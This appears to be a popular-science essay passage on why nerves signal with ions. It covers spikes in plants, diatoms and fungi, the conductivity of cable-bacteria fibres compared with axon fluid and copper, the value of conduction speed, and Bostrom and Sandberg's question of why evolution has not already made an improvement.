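Plants and algae produce spikes without a nervous system. A Venus flytrap closes when an insect bends its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds, and each touch sends a spike across the leaf. Land plants have no four-domain sodium or calcium channels. Their spikes depend largely on chloride leaving the cell, which has the same electrical effect as sodium entering. The giant cells of the freshwater alga *Chara* produce spikes that last several seconds.

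Diatoms, single-celled algae with glassy shells, produce much faster spikes. Fux and colleagues describe spikes that last a few milliseconds, close to the duration of animal spikes, and are carried by sodium and calcium. In 2019, Katherine Helliwell and colleagues showed that one diatom produces its fast currents with single-domain channels, which belong to a different family from the channels in our nerves. So a lineage very distant from animals evolved a similar spike with another kind of channel. Fungi also produce spikes in their threads, and colonies of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* coordinate their growth with waves of potassium.

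Repetition of this kind counts against an accident in one lineage. Suppose that cells had three equally accessible ways to send a fast signal. The chance that three independent lineages would all choose the same one is

(1/3)² = 1/9

If only one way worked, all three lineages would have to use it. Finding ions in all three would then favour this hypothesis by nine to one, and finding them in more lineages would strengthen the case.

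However, the lineages were not independent, because diatoms, plants and animals all inherited a membrane, ion pumps, a voltage difference and a set of channels. Each could evolve a spike by modifying these parts, while any other method would have required new ones. All three might therefore use ions even if something better existed, so the odds fall from nine to one towards even.

A convergence from fully separate starting points would be stronger evidence. Conway Morris gives the example of bacteria and archaea, the two great divisions of microbes, which each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. The different channels in plants, diatoms and animals partly meet that standard. They are good evidence that ion currents are the easiest way for a cell with a charged membrane to send a fast signal, but they can't show that ion currents are the best way, because there is no known lineage without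 a charged membrane for comparison.

### Whether a cell could use electrons

The obvious alternative is to carry signals with electrons, as a wire does. Cells already move electrons when they release energy from food, but usually only a few millionths of a millimetre, from one protein to the next. Cable bacteria move them over centimetres. These bacteria live in mud as threads of thousands of cells joined end to end. In each thread, cells deep in the mud take electrons from sulphide, and cells near the surface pass them to oxygen. A team led from Aarhus University in Denmark described the bacteria in 2012.

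The current runs through fibres about 50 nanometres thick along the outside of the thread. In 2019, Filip Meysman and colleagues attached electrodes to the threads and measured currents over distances of up to about a centimetre. The best fibres had a conductivity of 79 siemens per centimetre.

| Material | Conductivity (siemens per metre) | Compared with fluid in an axon |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid in an axon | about 1 | 1 |
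| Best cable-bacteria fibre | 7,900 | 8,000 |
| Copper | 60 million | 60 million |

Copper is still about 7,500 times better, but in a nerve the comparison with the axon's own fluid matters more. The delay in a wire wrapped in membrane grows with the square of its length, as it does in a chip's wires:

delay ≈ 0.4 × R × C × L²

R and C are the resistance and capacitance of one metre of the wire, and L is its total length. For a solid wire of the bacterial material, 1 micrometre thick and wrapped in one ordinary membrane, R is about 160 million ohms and C about 31 billionths of a farad. A signal would take about 20 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres, the same as in a thin myelinated axon. With 20 layers of membrane, it would take one millisecond, about the same as in the fastest vertebrate axons, which are more than ten times as thick and so take up far more space.

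Over a metre, the delay would be 100 times longer, or about 100 milliseconds even with the 20 layers, and a thick axon would be much faster. The signal in a plain wire also weakens with distance. Chips and axons avoid both problems by renewing the signal along the way, but cable bacteria have nothing comparable. They carry a steady current for their metabolism, and nobody has found them sending signals.

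A nerve made from such fibres would also need switches. Researchers have influenced the current in a thread with an external voltage in the laboratory, but the bacteria aren't known to switch it themselves. Insulation is less of an obstacle, because each fibre seems to have a non-conducting protein shell around a nickel-containing core. Air is a more serious obstacle. Meysman's group found that fibres exposed to it gradually lost their conductivity, and an animal's brain needs a constant supply of oxygen.

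The wire would also have to exchange signals with ordinary cells. An enzyme that transfers electrons between molecules typically moves hundreds or a few thousand a second, while one open sodium channel passes about 12 million ions a second. A brief pulse might not need the enzymes, because charge on the wire's surface attracts or repels nearby ions. In 1959, José del Castillo and John Moore slid a metal wire inside a squid's giant axon, and spikes travelled faster along the part that contained the wire.

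Their experiment casts doubt on the claim that every step towards a new system would do harm. A length of wire improved the axon at once, while the axon kept its channels, its membrane and both its ends. A short conducting fibre inside a living axon might also have given a small advantage, which selection could have extended. But the fibre would have to grow in the right place, withstand oxygen and exchange charge with the fluid around it, and no animal is known to have one. Cable bacteria show that living cells can build good conductors, which counts against the view that evolution could never have produced a better conductor than salt water. They don't show whether an animal could have turned such a conductor into a nerve.

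### Whether speed was worth having

Slow muscles and senses limit what an animal can gain from faster nerves. The light-sensitive cells of the eye take tens of milliseconds to respond. When a tap stretches the calf muscle, the signal travels about 1.5 metres in total to the spinal cord and back, which takes 27 milliseconds at 55 metres a second. The muscle then needs around 100 milliseconds to reach full force, so even infinitely fast nerves would shorten the whole response by only about a fifth.

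A gain of a fifth could still save an animal's life, and large animals would gain more in absolute terms. In 2010, Heather More and colleagues found that an elephant's leg nerves conduct at about 70 metres a second, less than twice the speed in a shrew. At that speed, a signal takes nearly 60 milliseconds to travel 2 metres up the leg and 2 metres back. This delay has no obvious benefit for the elephant. Giant axons and myelin are further evidence that speed was often valuable, because both require extra space and materials.

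So a lack of demand for speed can't explain why no animal replaced ion signalling. It better explains low firing rates and slow membranes, which save energy where speed matters little.

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg offered a way to separate such cases in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), an essay on human enhancement. They suggest asking why evolution hasn't already made a proposed improvement to the body, and they recognise three kinds of good answer. Conditions may have changed, so an old compromise no longer makes sense. People may value something that never helped their ancestors reproduce. Or evolution may have been unable to make the improvement because biology can't build it, the lineage was stuck on a local optimum, or there hasn't been enough time.

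| Possible improvement | Could evolution build it? | Did it have a reason to? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster channels and better-insulated axons | Yes, in many lineages | Yes, where speed mattered |
| Much higher average firing in the cortex | Probably, with more food | Little, if the extra spikes added little |
| Conducting fibres inside axons | Unknown; bacteria have fibres, no known animal does | Probably, in long nerves |
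| Silicon transistors | No, given how they are made | Irrelevant |

Lock-in is the natural explanation only for the absence of conducting fibres, and even these may be absent because they would never work in an animal. Firing rates are a case of changed conditions, since extra food was hard for our ancestors to find but many people today could easily supply a brain that used a few more watts. Bostrom and Sandberg's question can mislead, because it is easy to invent a hidden drawback for almost any improvement. Comparing species in which the benefits differ, such as crustaceans with and without myelin, helps guard against this.

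Faster neurons would help most with long chains of abstract thought, but until recently such thought may have brought our ancestors few extra children. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or some 200 human generations. Even if evolution could reach a faster substrate through steps that were each useful, 200 generations would be far too few.
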